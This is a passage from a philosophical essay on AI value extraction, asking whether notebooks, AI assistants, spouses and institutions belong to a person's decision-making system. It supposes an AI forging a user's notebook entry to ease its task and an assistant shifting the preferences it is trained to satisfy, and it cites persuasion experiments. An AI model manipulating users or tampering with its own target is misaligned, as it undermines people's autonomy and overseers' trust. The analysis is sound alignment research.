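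The simple formula has a serious flaw if the AI can write in the notebook as well as read it. Suppose that the AI finds it slightly easier to pay the food bank. It could write "food bank" on Ana's page, pay the food bank, and score 6. What she wants is presumably to support the charity that she chose, so the formula should use n₀, the entry as she originally wrote it:

U(c, n₀) = 6 if c = n₀, and 0 otherwise

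A brain-only method can discover this too, if it tests more than ordinary paydays. On an ordinary payday, Ana would follow a forged entry without noticing. But if someone told her about the forgery, she would be angry and try to find out what the page used to say. That reaction depends on her brain, so the method can infer from it that she cares about her own decision, not whatever is on the page. If she also said she would want to reconsider if she learned that the charity had invented its results, the formula would need a further condition.

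The extended view and the input view agree about whom to pay on an ordinary day. They differ when something happens to the notebook:

| What happens | If the notebook is part of Ana's mind | If the notebook is an input |
|---|---|---|
| She is asleep and the notebook is closed | She is committed to the malaria charity | She is committed to the charity that she chose, whichever it is |
| Someone forges a new entry | Her commitment may change, unless past endorsement is necessary | She has the same commitment and false information about it |
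| The notebook burns | She loses part of what made up her commitment | She keeps the commitment but loses information about it |
| A simulation leaves the notebook out | Part of Ana is missing | Ana is missing some information |

Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto believes an entry that somebody else has put in his notebook, but they don't give a definite answer. They do say that interfering with a person's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. This makes their view attractive because it explains why an AI shouldn't edit Ana's notebook for its own convenience. The corrected formula also gives the AI no reason to edit the notebook, and it gives a clearer answer about the forgery. If the forged page has become part of Ana's mind, the AI might think that her values have changed and that it should serve the new ones. If the page is an input, the AI should tell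 her about the forgery and pay the charity she chose.

The fire example also supports the input view. If Ana still wants to support the charity she chose, the AI can use her bank statements to identify it and help her do so. If the notebook held the commitment, it is less clear that she still has one for the AI to serve. A defender of the extended mind could say that she would want it restored, just as someone with amnesia may want their memories back. That reply is reasonable, but it depends on a desire that is still in Ana's brain.

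On the input view, Ana is committed to the malaria charity only while her brain supplies that want. Suppose she develops dementia, stops opening the notebook, and no longer understands what a pledge is. Whatever entry the method shows her brain, she will not make a payment or get angry about a forgery. The notebook would also have lost the features that made Otto's notebook count as part of his mind, since she neither uses it nor endorses its contents. Neither view then gives an AI grounds for saying that she is still committed to the charity. Someone who thinks the AI should keep paying the charity would have to argue that the AI should honour what she wanted in the past.

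## What if the tool is an AI assistant?

Suppose Ana replaces her notebook with an AI assistant such as ChatGPT. Like the notebook, it keeps her list of pledges, but it also answers when she asks where next year's money should go. Such assistants run on large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing.

The notebook contains only what Ana wrote in it. The assistant can compare her malaria charity with one she has never heard of and tell her which is better, so it produces evaluations as well as storing them. *The extended hollowed mind*, an article about AI in education, similarly distinguishes calculators and search engines, which take over procedures and retrieval, from language models, which can also do the reasoning that combines facts into a judgment.

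The assistant also adapts to Ana. If she responds well to stories about individual children, it may tell her more of them. Millions of other people may be using the same assistant, and the company that trains it can change how it answers. Autonomy's *The ethics of extension* raises the similar worry that, if phones are part of our minds, firms with their own interests possess, monitor and partly manipulate parts of our minds. If the assistant were part of Ana's mind, a software update could change what she values overnight.

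### Does an assistant pass the notebook test?

Otto's notebook counted as part of his mind because he used it constantly, could easily access its contents, endorsed them automatically and had endorsed them in the past. Anyone with an AI assistant on their phone can meet the first two conditions.

The automatic endorsement condition is harder to apply. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that people shouldn't automatically endorse what a language model tells them, so a model that someone uses well is "consulted, not extended". It instead adopts the term "AI extenders", from José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold, which doesn't require automatic endorsement. The advice against automatic endorsement is sensible, but Clark and Chalmers's condition concerns what people do, not what they should do. Under that condition, the assistant stays outside Ana's mind only as long as she checks its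 recommendations, and becomes part of it if she stops. A value extraction method that relied on this condition would give the assistant the most influence over the values of people who check it least.

Clark and Chalmers had doubts about requiring past endorsement, but for an assistant this condition matters most. The pledges Ana dictated last year meet it, but the ranking of charities the assistant has just produced does not. Ana might reply that she endorsed the assistant as a whole when she decided to trust it, but Gertler's Elsa also agreed in advance to accept whatever the demon put into her head.

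An assistant may do better than a notebook on tests of two-way influence. According to *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, an AI becomes more like a component of someone's thinking as their exchanges become reciprocal, personal and tied to that person's projects. Reliability and dependence aren't enough; the person and the AI must also maintain a shared record of events that shapes several kinds of thinking. Researchers could test for this by checking whether Ana's recollections change the assistant's record and whether what it retrieves changes what she later remembers, and an assistant with a long memory might pass.

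*Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) proposes a category between creating something intentionally and extending one's mind into a tool. A letter that Ana starts and her assistant finishes might be "midtended" in this sense. The term could describe well how the letter was written, but a value extraction method would still need a way to determine whether the opinions in it are hers.

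Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, asked whether an AI could itself be an extended system, rather than part of a human one. They connected a language model to a database of 58 of Andy Clark's publications so that it could look up relevant passages before answering questions as if it were him. They concluded that this "Digital Andy" did not qualify as an extended AI, which leaves open whether Ana's assistant could be part of her.

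Oliveira (2025), in *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability*, accepts that an AI could meet the usual conditions but considers this dangerous, because an AI can change its user's preferences. Oliveira adds a condition called maintainability, which requires the person to keep checking whether to keep relying on the tool. A reviewer asked what would happen if the AI did the checking. Oliveira answers that the AI must remain subordinate to the human and have an off switch, and that people should avoid extending their minds into such systems until they understand them better. But an off switch helps Ana only if she can tell when to use it, and the assistant may influence that judgment too.

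### How an AI could help to set its own target

Kanwal and Tran (2026) point out in *Constructive Alignment* that an AI that interacts with people helps form their preferences, so it becomes "part of the process that generates the signals it is designed to optimize". If alignment means only satisfying the preferences people express, they argue, that standard can't distinguish an AI that respects people from one that wins their agreement by changing what they want.

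This argument works wherever the mind ends. Combining it with the extended mind thesis suggests a more direct kind of circularity. The following version is an inference from the two ideas, not an argument that Kanwal and Tran make:

1. Developers aim an AI at whatever Ana's decision-making system values.
2. That system includes any tool that she uses and trusts in the right way.
3. She uses and trusts an AI assistant in that way, so the system includes the assistant.
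4. What the system values therefore depends partly on the assistant's tendencies.
5. If the assistant is the AI that the developers are aiming, its tendencies help to set its own target.

If the assistant and the AI are unrelated products, the last step doesn't apply, but the assistant's developer still influences what counts as Ana's values, and as her neighbour's. A method like Ku's, which combines the utility functions of many people, would then count the same assistant's tendencies once for every person who relied on it.

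Including the assistant is harmless if it only stores what Ana decided. One way to check is to imagine replacing it with an assistant that has different tendencies. If both would report the same pledge, the assistant's tendencies make no difference to the target. If Ana asks instead which charity saves the most children's lives per pound, the two assistants might give different answers, but evidence can show which answer is better, and the goal is still hers. The problem is serious if she asks what she ought to care about and adopts the answer without any standard of her own to judge it by. A different assistant would have given her different values, and no fact about charities could show which assistant was mistaken.

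A simple model shows when the loop corrects itself and when it doesn't. Let h be the percentage of her donations that Ana would give to the malaria charity if she decided alone, with the rest going to a food bank. Let a be the percentage that the assistant tends to favour, and k the assistant's weight in the combined system, between 0 and 1. The extracted target is

t = (1 − k) × h + k × a

Suppose Ana favours 80%, the assistant favours 20%, and they have equal weight, so k is 0.5. The target is then 50%. If the developers retrain the assistant to favour 50% and extract the target again, they get 65%. Repeating the process gives 72.5%, and eventually a target very close to Ana's 80%. The loop corrects itself as long as Ana has some weight and doesn't change her mind.

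But Ana may change her mind because of the assistant. Suppose that in each round she moves a tenth of the way towards the position it held at the start of that round. The long-run targets are then:

| Assistant's weight (k) | Target if Ana's view stays fixed | Target if her view drifts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (outside the boundary) | 80% | 74.5% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 70% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |

When k is 1, the assistant has all the weight, and retraining changes nothing because the target is whatever the assistant already favours. If Ana's view also drifts, it ends up at 20% too, and a later check would find that she and the assistant agree perfectly.

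Real values don't reduce to one percentage, and nobody has measured k for a real person, but k could grow with use. Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, warn that generative AI is likely to replace some of students' thinking. Training could make matters worse. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that existing alignment methods assume preferences stay fixed, and so can implicitly reward an AI for changing them in ways that people may not want. For an assistant trained to match Ana's preferences, changing them might be easier than meeting them, just as an AI could forge her notebook entry and then follow it.

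### Do assistants change what people say they think?

The drift in the table is invented, but experiments have found that AI can shift people's stated views. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment. Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. People given a biased writing assistant were twice as likely as those writing unaided to produce a paragraph that matched the assistant's bias, and they were also more likely to say they held that view.

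*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two more experiments that Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues have since run, with 2,582 participants in total. Dolan (2026) describes both in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote unaided, some first read a list of the AI's arguments for testing, and some were shown suggestions as they typed that the researchers had programmed to favour testing. On a five-point scale, people who saw suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than those who wrote unaided. The list had a weaker effect. About 30% of the people who saw suggestions accepted none of them, and their views shifted too.

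The other experiment measured the views of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who wrote with a biased assistant moved towards its position, while the control group didn't. Warning people about the bias beforehand or telling them immediately afterwards didn't reduce the shift. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three quarters of those who got suggestions thought they were "reasonable and balanced".

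These researchers biased their assistants on purpose and measured only short-term effects. *Reactive Writers* (2026) notes that even apparently neutral models have systematic political and moral biases, but those may be weaker than the ones in the experiments. *Reactive Writers* also found that people writing with an opinionated assistant put less effort into searching their memories for ideas and more into judging and developing the AI's ideas.

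It isn't clear what kind of change the autocomplete experiments measured. Williams-Ceci suggests that people may adjust their stated views to match what they have written, infer their views from it, or have the AI's arguments fresh in their minds. If Ana concludes from an essay partly written by autocomplete that she must prefer food banks, she may have a false belief about herself. An AI that relied on her own account of her preferences would record this mistake as one of her values.

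Conversation can have larger effects. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments involving 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, which typically lasted about 14 minutes. Elite competitive debaters shifted opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI systems shifted it 4.6 points more than the debaters did (95% interval 3.1 to 6.1).

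In one experiment, an AI limited to short messages at human speed did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. Its usual advantage therefore seems to come from supplying more information more quickly. If that information is true and relevant, some of the shift may be learning, which an AI serving Ana should support. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children, so AI can influence charitable giving like Ana's.

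The best evidence here on how long such effects last comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). UK adults spent an average of nine minutes discussing political issues with a model that researchers had told to persuade them. A month after a single conversation with one such model, GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained. But Ana talks to her assistant every day, and these experiments don't show whether small shifts add up over years. The models were also trying to persuade people, which an ordinary assistant may not be doing.

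### Three ways to limit its influence

The simplest response is to exclude AI from the boundary and treat Ana's assistant as an input. This blocks the step that makes its tendencies part of her values. Little is lost when the assistant only stores her decisions, because a method can look up her pledge there just as it could in the notebook. The loss is greater for someone with Otto's memory loss who has worked out what he wants over months of conversation with an assistant. His brain may now hold only fragments of the reasoning, and without the assistant's record the method might find no settled view. Excluding the assistant also doesn't undo its past influence. In the table, the target still ends up at 74.5% when Ana's view drifts, because by then the influence is in her brain.

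Going by Ana's values from before she used the assistant would keep the target at 80%. According to Kanwal and Tran, alignment methods that learn from demonstrations already favour a person's early preferences, while those that learn from ratings given after an interaction favour later ones. An AI could still combine Ana's earlier values with new facts, so it wouldn't have to keep funding a charity that had invented its results. But it would ignore any real change in her values, even one unrelated to AI, such as a change that came with having a child. It would also need good records of what she used to value. Someone who has used an assistant since learning to read has no adult self from before it.

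The remaining option is to count only what Ana endorsed without the assistant's help. Mor Naaman, who worked on the autocomplete experiments, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI, so that "at least I know that the seed [of the idea] is mine". A value extraction method could ask for Ana's opinion before the assistant offers one. Asking her to discount the influence afterwards would be risky, because telling people about the bias didn't reverse the shift in the experiments. A log of the suggestions she accepted wouldn't be enough either, because people who accepted none were also influenced.

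This option also discards some values that Ana would defend. She might have come to care about farm animals through a long, honest conversation with the assistant, and nobody would discount that concern if it had come from a book. It is also hard to say what counts as unaided. If a friend recommends the food bank after asking the same assistant, Ana may never know that AI was involved.

Other approaches are meant to avoid choosing one version of the person. Kanwal and Tran describe a rule that permits an AI's plan only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences being considered. Doing nothing always satisfies this rule, so they expect it to lead to inaction often. Their own approach lets preferences change but limits how an AI may influence them. One limit is that the person, judging by their final preferences, would endorse what happened along the way. An assistant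 could meet this condition by changing Ana thoroughly enough, so their separate limit on manipulation is also needed.

Excluding the assistant from the boundary seems right for Ana, but doing so requires checking how it has already influenced her. Her unaided opinions are probably the best guide to what she wants now, and records from before she used the assistant can show where to look for its influence. If she used to give 80% of her donations to the malaria charity and now says 50%, the AI could show her both figures and ask what changed her mind, preferably before she discusses the change with the assistant.

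## Do other people and institutions belong to the system?

Leaving an AI assistant outside the boundary does Ana little harm as long as the method can still look up what she stored there. Leaving out her husband is harder to justify. They have made decisions together for decades, and unlike the assistant, he can't be retrained overnight by a company. A socially wide boundary would include him, and perhaps her employer's pension scheme too. The argument for such a boundary is that some groups and institutions remember, calculate or keep to a plan better than their members would alone.

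### Couples and crews

The psychologist Daniel Wegner used the term transactive memory for a system in which people share the work of remembering. Each person remembers some things in detail and has a rough idea of what the others know. If Ana knows that her husband knows the password for the pension website, she can ask him for it without having to memorize it herself.

Wegner, Raymond and Erber (1991), in *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships*, tested this idea on 59 couples who had been dating for at least three months. Some people stayed with their partners, and others joined a stranger of the opposite sex from another couple. Each pair silently studied 64 sentences on seven subjects, such as food, history and television, and expected a joint memory test. The experimenters told some pairs which partner should remember which subjects. After five minutes on a jigsaw puzzle, everyone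 wrote down what they remembered, working alone. These are the average numbers of items that at least one member of the pair recalled:

| Pair | No subjects assigned | Subjects assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Dating couple | 31.4 | 23.8 |
| Strangers | 27.6 | 30.1 |

The couples seem to have arrived with a division of labour, which the experimenters' plan disrupted. In a questionnaire, partners agreed about which of them knew more on 5.5 of the seven subjects, compared with 4.0 for strangers.

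The drop from 31.4 to 23.8 is statistically strong (p < 0.001). The couples' lead over strangers when nobody assigned subjects is much weaker, and only just passed a one-sided test. Couples led because each partner remembered more than each stranger did (18.9 items against 16.3), not because they split up the list more efficiently. This could mean that a couple is one memory system, or that a person's own memory works better in familiar company.

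The effect may be clearer in longer relationships. *Reaping what they sow* reports that 20 long-married older couples recalled more details of events together than alone, while 20 young couples did not.

The best-known study of a larger group is *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), in which the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins describes the navigation team on a US Navy helicopter carrier. Near land, sailors on each side of the ship sight landmarks through a telescope and report their compass bearings by telephone. One sailor writes the bearings down, and another draws them as lines on a chart. If a lighthouse is due north and a water tower is due east, the ship is where a line running south from the lighthouse crosses a line running west from the tower. The sailor who draws the lines works out the ship's position without having seen the landmarks. When the ship's main compass failed on the way into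 harbour, the crew had to correct the bearings by hand. After some confusion, they settled into a way of sharing the arithmetic that nobody had planned.

We can reasonably say that the crew as a whole works out where the ship is, but it is less clear that the crew as a whole wants anything. The destination comes from orders, and a sailor taking bearings may care mainly about shore leave. An AI that inferred a desire to reach the harbour from the whole team would learn little about how to help that sailor. Wegner's couples didn't choose their goal either, since the experimenters asked them to memorise the sentences.

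### Willpower from outside

Self-control is more closely related to values than memory is, because it affects which of their conflicting preferences people act on. Heath and Anderson (2009), in *Procrastination and the Extended Will*, argue that people owe much of their self-control to outside arrangements. Experiments have found that people choose irrationally in many ways, yet most people manage their lives fairly well. Heath and Anderson explain this difference by arguing that the experiments take away the supports people normally rely on.

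Their main example is procrastination, in which someone puts off an unpleasant task although they know that waiting will make things worse and expect to regret it. Heath and Anderson describe this using hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to give a delay much more weight when it is close. In a common formula, a reward of size A after a delay of D is worth

A / (1 + kD)

where k measures impatience. Suppose Ana's k is 1 per year, and on payday she can either spend £100 or put it into savings that will be worth £160 a year later. On payday itself, spending is worth 100 to her and saving is worth 160/2 = 80, so she spends. If she decides a year before payday, spending is worth 100/2 = 50 and saving is worth 160/3 ≈ 53, so she plans to save. A pension scheme that takes the money before it reaches her account carries out the plan.

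Some supports are physical, like running shoes left in front of the coffee maker, and others are social. In many couples, the person least likely to buy junk food does the shopping, and some partners give each other what Heath and Anderson call a "license to nag". People also have supports they never chose. Going to bed took less willpower when television stations went off the air around midnight and the buses stopped running for the night.

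Heath and Anderson cite evidence that students in their first years of college procrastinate much more than other people, but that this is a poor guide to how they will work elsewhere. They point out that many students have just left the parents and routines that kept them working. In an experiment by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch (2002), students could set their own binding deadlines for three papers. Handing in a paper early gained them nothing and handing it in late lost them marks, but most still spread the deadlines out, evidently because they expected to need the pressure.

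Heath and Anderson think that outside aids are often proper parts of a person's cognitive system. But in their account of procrastination, they judge success by the person's own standards. Delay is a failure because the person expects to regret it, and software that blocks the web helps her self-control only if she wants to get on with her work. Anderson (2013), in *Extended will, procrastination, and executive autonomy*, distinguishes choosing one's intentions from being able to carry them out, and says that outside supports can strengthen the ability to carry them out. On this view, Ana's employer could supply much of her ability to save without supplying her reason for saving.

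Supports can also favour one of a person's preferences over another. Heath and Anderson describe a study of women who had decided before labour to do without pain relief. Most changed their minds once active labour began, and almost all of those returned to their original view within three months of the birth. A midwife who refused them pain relief would have enforced their long-standing preference. Yet Heath and Anderson say one might easily side with the preference the women had during labour, because only then did they fully appreciate the value of pain relief. An AI that counted the midwife as part of the women's decision-making systems would be assuming that their earlier preference should prevail.

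### Markets with random traders

Institutions can make people look more rational than they are. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced the human traders in a market experiment with programs that made random bids and offers. The market was a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both announce prices and trade when a bid meets an offer. The programs couldn't learn or plan, but one rule stopped buyers from paying more than the value they had been assigned for the goods, and sellers from accepting less than their assigned cost. This rule was enough to bring the market close to 100% of the possible gains from trade.

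A smaller market with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Two buyers value an item at £10 and £4, and two sellers have costs of £2 and £8. Each buyer bids a random amount between zero and her value, and each seller asks a random amount between his cost and £12. Buyers and sellers meet in random pairs, and a pair trades if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. The table gives the total gain from each possible trade and the chance that each pair trades when they meet.

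| Buyer's value | Seller with cost £2 | Seller with cost £8 |
|---|---|---|
| £10 | Gain £8, chance 32% | Gain £2, chance 5% |
| £4 | Gain £2, chance 5% | Loss £4, chance 0% |

The most valuable trade happens first 76% of the time. The other two traders then can't trade, so the total gain is £8. Otherwise, two poor trades eventually take place, for a total gain of £4. The average gain is about £7.05, or 88% of the best possible result. Without the rule against losses, all four traders would eventually trade, and the total gain would always be £4, or 50% of the best possible result.

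An observer who saw only the final distribution of goods might conclude that the traders were shrewd. A method like Ku's could make the same mistake, because it prefers decision algorithms that make a system look rational. Ana's savings may be in good order because of her employer's payroll department. In that case, an AI that credited her with careful planning would be wrong.

However, the random traders did contribute one thing, the limit on what each would pay or accept. Without those limits, the market couldn't have directed the goods to the buyers who valued them most. So the experiment suggests that an institution can substitute for much of a person's reasoning, but not that it also supplies their values.

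Even this division is disputed. Gode and Sunder count the rule against losses as part of the market, but other economists object that it is a restriction on the traders, which would mean that some of the rationality belongs to them. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* reproduced the original results but found that they depended crucially on a previously unnoticed detail of the trading rules. Real traders also do things that random ones don't. In *Double Auction Dynamics*, Gode and Sunder (2003) used random traders to explain some puzzling effects of price controls in laboratory markets, and their model accounted for many of the effects but not all.

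### Scaffolds that serve someone else

The philosopher Kim Sterelny accepts that people depend heavily on tools and on each other, but he doesn't infer that tools or other people are parts of their minds. In *Minds: extended or scaffolded?* (2010), he compares thinking to digestion. Humans rely on cooking to help digest food, but we needn't count a saucepan as part of the stomach. Sterelny prefers to say that people build and inherit surroundings that support them, as beavers do with dams. Greenwood explains in *Is mind extended or scaffolded?* (2015) that, on this view, the cases philosophers call extended minds are extreme cases of this support, or scaffolding.

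Sterelny places supports along three dimensions: how far a person trusts them, how closely they are fitted to that person, and whether one person or many use them. Otto's notebook is at the extreme on all three. Ana's husband comes fairly close, since she trusts him and they have adapted to each other over many years. The pension scheme is far from that extreme because it treats all the staff alike. Colombetti and Krueger's *Scaffoldings of the affective mind* applies the same framework to emotions, which also depend on objects and other people. Describing supports by degree seems more accurate than sorting them into parts and non-parts, though an AI would still have to decide what to infer Ana's values from.

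*Hostile Scaffolding*, by Timms and Spurrett, describes scaffolds that exploit people's ability to rely on outside structure and serve somebody else's interests, whereas most writing about scaffolds assumes that they serve their users. Its examples include electronic gambling machines, many of which play cheerful music when someone who has bet $1 wins back 40 cents, so that a loss feels like a win. Spurrett's *On Hostile and Oppressive Affective Technologies* adds the cigarette, whose makers refined the way it delivers nicotine and made it more harmful.

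Jan Slaby had raised a related worry about offices in *Mind Invasion* (2016). He criticised other philosophers for imagining a user who chooses supports to manage their own feelings, such as music to cheer themselves up. A new employee doesn't choose the mood of a workplace this way. They may gradually take on their colleagues' enthusiasm and habit of answering messages at night, until working long hours feels like their own wish, even though it may suit the employer much better than it suits them.

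These cases are a serious problem for any boundary that depends only on how much a person uses and trusts something. By that standard, a gambling machine would count most clearly as part of its most devoted player, and an AI that served the player and machine together might help them keep the gambling going. However, something can work against a person without being outside them, since a craving in the player's brain may do as much damage as the machine.

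### Status games and growing up together

Other people also influence what someone believes is right. In the 2021 LessWrong discussion of Ku's talk, a commenter said that people's basic norms do little to determine their actual moral views, which depend largely on the status games around them. In a status game, people compete for standing and can gain respect by holding or displaying the right opinions. The commenter asked what Ku's method would do if many people were in games that made them want to protect their moral views from further reflection.

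The commenter was almost certainly Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and AI safety. The comment refers readers to "metaethical policing", an item in Dai's 2019 list of philosophical problems, for its writer's general views. Dai has also written elsewhere that morality is "in large part a status game". *Reminder morality is unsolved* describes how competition in such a game might pick out some accidental feature of human values and magnify it, sometimes to an absurd degree, while the people involved feel that they are making moral progress.

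Ku agreed that status games bias people's moral views but thought the method could handle this bias. The method gives little weight to a person's present opinions unless they fit the standards that person implicitly uses when reflecting. Ku calls changes in values that come from anything other than those standards distortions. Ku thought status games were a bigger problem for Christiano's proposal, which simulates the whole person, biases included. That seems right about Christiano's proposal, but status games could also affect the possible futures that Ku's method simulates.

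Suppose Ana's friends admire people who give to the local museum, and she starts giving to it although her own standards favour the malaria charity. Ku's method could identify that as a distortion. But suppose her friends have convinced her that a good person never reconsiders a commitment. This belief is now one of her standards, so the method would use it to judge other changes. Ku says that even a standard that a person ends up rejecting is better described as a reason that other standards overruled. Whether Ana rejects this one therefore depends on her other standards, which her friends may also have influenced. Ku expects differences in upbringing and surroundings to have only subtle effects on people's norms. If the effects are large, the reply doesn't answer the challenge.

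Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition gives other people a more positive role. His definition refers to what people would want if they "had grown up farther together". He included other people in the extrapolation partly to keep the social forces that make people nicer. He therefore assumes that more time together would, on the whole, improve people's values.

It might, if people spend that time exchanging arguments and learning how their actions affect others. They might also spend it copying whoever has the highest status. Suppose Ana thinks 80% of a charitable fund should go overseas, her neighbour thinks 60%, and a celebrated local donor thinks 10%. If they give all three opinions equal weight, they will agree on 50%. If Ana and her neighbour defer to the donor, they will agree on 10%. Yudkowsky's AI acts where people's extrapolated wishes agree, but the three agree completely in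 both cases, so their agreement doesn't show whether anyone has learned anything.

The rest of the definition gives some protection, because people who knew more and were closer to who they wished to be might stop deferring to the donor. But the AI would still need to specify the society in which they grow up together, including who talks to whom and whose approval matters. This is the same problem as choosing Ana's reference condition, except that the choice now has to be made for everyone at once.

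### Whose value is Ana's pension?

Suppose Ana's employer puts 5% of her salary into the pension scheme by default. Her husband chose a cautious fund for the money, and she wants to be able to stay in her home when she retires. One could try to find out whose values the arrangement expresses by changing one thing at a time:

| What is different | Contribution | Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | Cautious |
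| The employer's default is 8% | 8% | Cautious |
| Her husband enjoys taking risks | 5% | Mostly shares |
| Ana hopes to retire ten years earlier but never looks at the scheme | 5% | Cautious |

The employer's choice affects Ana's contribution and her husband's attitude affects her fund, but her own hopes affect neither. Real savers can be just as passive. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001) studied an American company that began to enrol new employees in its pension plan automatically. Many more took part than before, and a large share kept both the default contribution and the default fund, a combination that few earlier employees had chosen.

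Influence over the contribution doesn't show who values what. If it did, the 5% would be the employer's value and Ana would have no values about her retirement. But suppose an AI tells her that she is on course to be £300 a month short of what she needs to keep her home, and she immediately asks to pay in more. She had the goal of keeping her home all along, although it had no effect on the contribution until she learned that the two were in conflict. Her employer may not value the 5% either. Somebody in payroll might have copied the figure from an old scheme, or the company might have kept it low because it has to match whatever the staff pay in.

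Ana's husband knows which funds charge high fees, and she relies on this knowledge to get what she wants, just as she relies on him for the password. He also dislikes risk and would lie awake if their savings fell. That preference is his own, and an AI could take it into account by serving him as well as her.

The wish for a secure retirement is Ana's, the caution is her husband's, and the 5% default may not reflect anyone's values. If Ana came to share her husband's caution, it would be hers too. But if she had assumed that the 5% was her employer's advice on how much she needed to save, she would only have a false belief about what the default meant.

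### Counting one person twice

Wide boundaries cause a further problem when an AI combines the values of many people. If two people's systems overlap, whatever is in the overlap can be counted twice in the social welfare function in Ku's last step.

Suppose an AI must decide how cautiously to invest a fund that belongs to Ana, her husband and their neighbour. Ana and the neighbour would each put 30% into safe investments, and the husband would put in 90%. For simplicity, the AI takes the average. If a boundary contains both spouses, they have equal weight within it.

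| Boundaries | Ana | Husband | Neighbour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One around each person | 30% | 90% | 30% | 50% |
| Ana's also includes her husband | 60% | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Each spouse's includes the other | 60% | 60% | 30% | 50% |
| One around the couple, counted once | 60% (shared) | 60% (shared) | 30% | 45% |

In the second row, the husband counts once as himself and again as half of Ana's system, while Ana counts for only half a person. In the third row, the two errors cancel out. In the last row, nobody counts twice, but the couple together have no more say than their neighbour.

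The general rule is simple. Let wᵢⱼ be the weight that person j has in the system drawn around person i, with the weights in each system adding up to 1. When the AI averages the extracted values, person j counts as

cⱼ = w₁ⱼ + w₂ⱼ + … + wₙⱼ

people. Everyone counts equally only if this total is 1 for each of them. It will be higher for people on whom many others depend, such as a popular preacher or a parent with several grown-up children who follow their advice.

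Institutions could gain even more influence. If an employer's default had a weight of 0.2 in the systems of 1,000 employees, it would count as much as 200 people, and the employees together would count as 800. The employer could increase its share by making the default harder to change, and a casino could do the same by making its machines more absorbing.

An AI could correct for this if it knew all the weights. It would work out how much of each extracted utility function came from each person and count each person's contribution once. But that means separating Ana's values from her husband's, which the wide boundary was supposed to make unnecessary. Boundaries around brains avoid the physical overlap, since almost no two people share brain tissue.

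They don't remove every kind of double counting. If Ana cares about her husband's peace of mind, her own brain contains a preference for safe investments, so his wish for them affects the result through both his preferences and hers. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a similar objection to utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that does most to satisfy people's preferences or make them happy. He argued that if preferences about other people's lives count, people whom others favour get more than their share. Whoever designs the social welfare function would face this problem even if everyone agreed on where Ana's decision-making system ends.

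## Does being part of the decision process make a contribution count?

An AI could draw the boundary of Ana's decision-making system correctly, count everyone exactly once, and still not know which influences inside it to serve. Being inside the boundary makes something part of the system that makes her decisions (membership), but doesn't establish that an AI should act on its contribution (authority). For example, Yudkowsky's Fred has hatred inside him that doesn't count toward what he wants, and there are real cases like his.

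In 2003 the neurologists Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow described a 40-year-old schoolteacher who had started to collect child pornography and make advances to his young stepdaughter. He said he had never been attracted to children before, and he knew his behaviour was wrong. A scan showed a large tumour displacing part of his right orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes that helps people hold back impulses. Surgeons removed the tumour and the urges disappeared. Months later he began collecting pornography again, and a new scan showed that the tumour had grown back.

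The tumour was inside the man's skull, so a boundary around his brain, or any wider one, includes it. Even if we exclude the tumour as a foreign growth, the urges presumably arose in ordinary brain tissue that it was squeezing, and that tissue is still inside the boundary.

His case is weaker evidence about authority than it looks, because an AI should refuse to serve such urges in anyone, to protect children. A harmless example avoids this problem. Suppose a tumour makes Ana crave teapots. She spends her evenings bidding for them and is miserable about it. Few people would want an AI to help her win the auctions, although the craving is in her brain. Yet she would want it to honour her charitable pledge, even if the only record of it is on paper. Now suppose she loves the teapots and is glad to have found a hobby. The tumour is the same, but it is no longer obvious that the AI should refuse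 to help.

### Endorsement

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed an explanation for this difference in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). People want things like teapots, but they also have higher-order desires about which of their desires should move them to act. Frankfurt compared two drug addicts with the same craving. One hates his addiction and doesn't want to act on the craving, while the other is happy to. Frankfurt thought that when the unwilling addict takes the drug, he can meaningfully say that the force moving him is not his own.

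By this test, an AI should serve the desires that Ana wants to act on, wherever they come from. It should help her with the teapots only if she is glad to have the craving. It should honour the pledge if she wants what she wrote in her notebook to guide her payments.

Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a higher-order desire is only another desire, so it is unclear why it should have special authority. If Ana's wish to be rid of the craving counts only because she endorses that wish, she needs a third-order desire to support it, then a fourth, and so on. Frankfurt first answered that someone can commit to a desire so decisively that no question remains at any higher level. He later compared this to checking a sum. Someone who gets the same answer twice and has no reason to doubt it can reasonably stop, although a third check is always possible. In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), he relied instead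 on satisfaction, meaning no interest in changing one's desires. That lack of interest has to come from understanding one's desires, not from never having thought about them.

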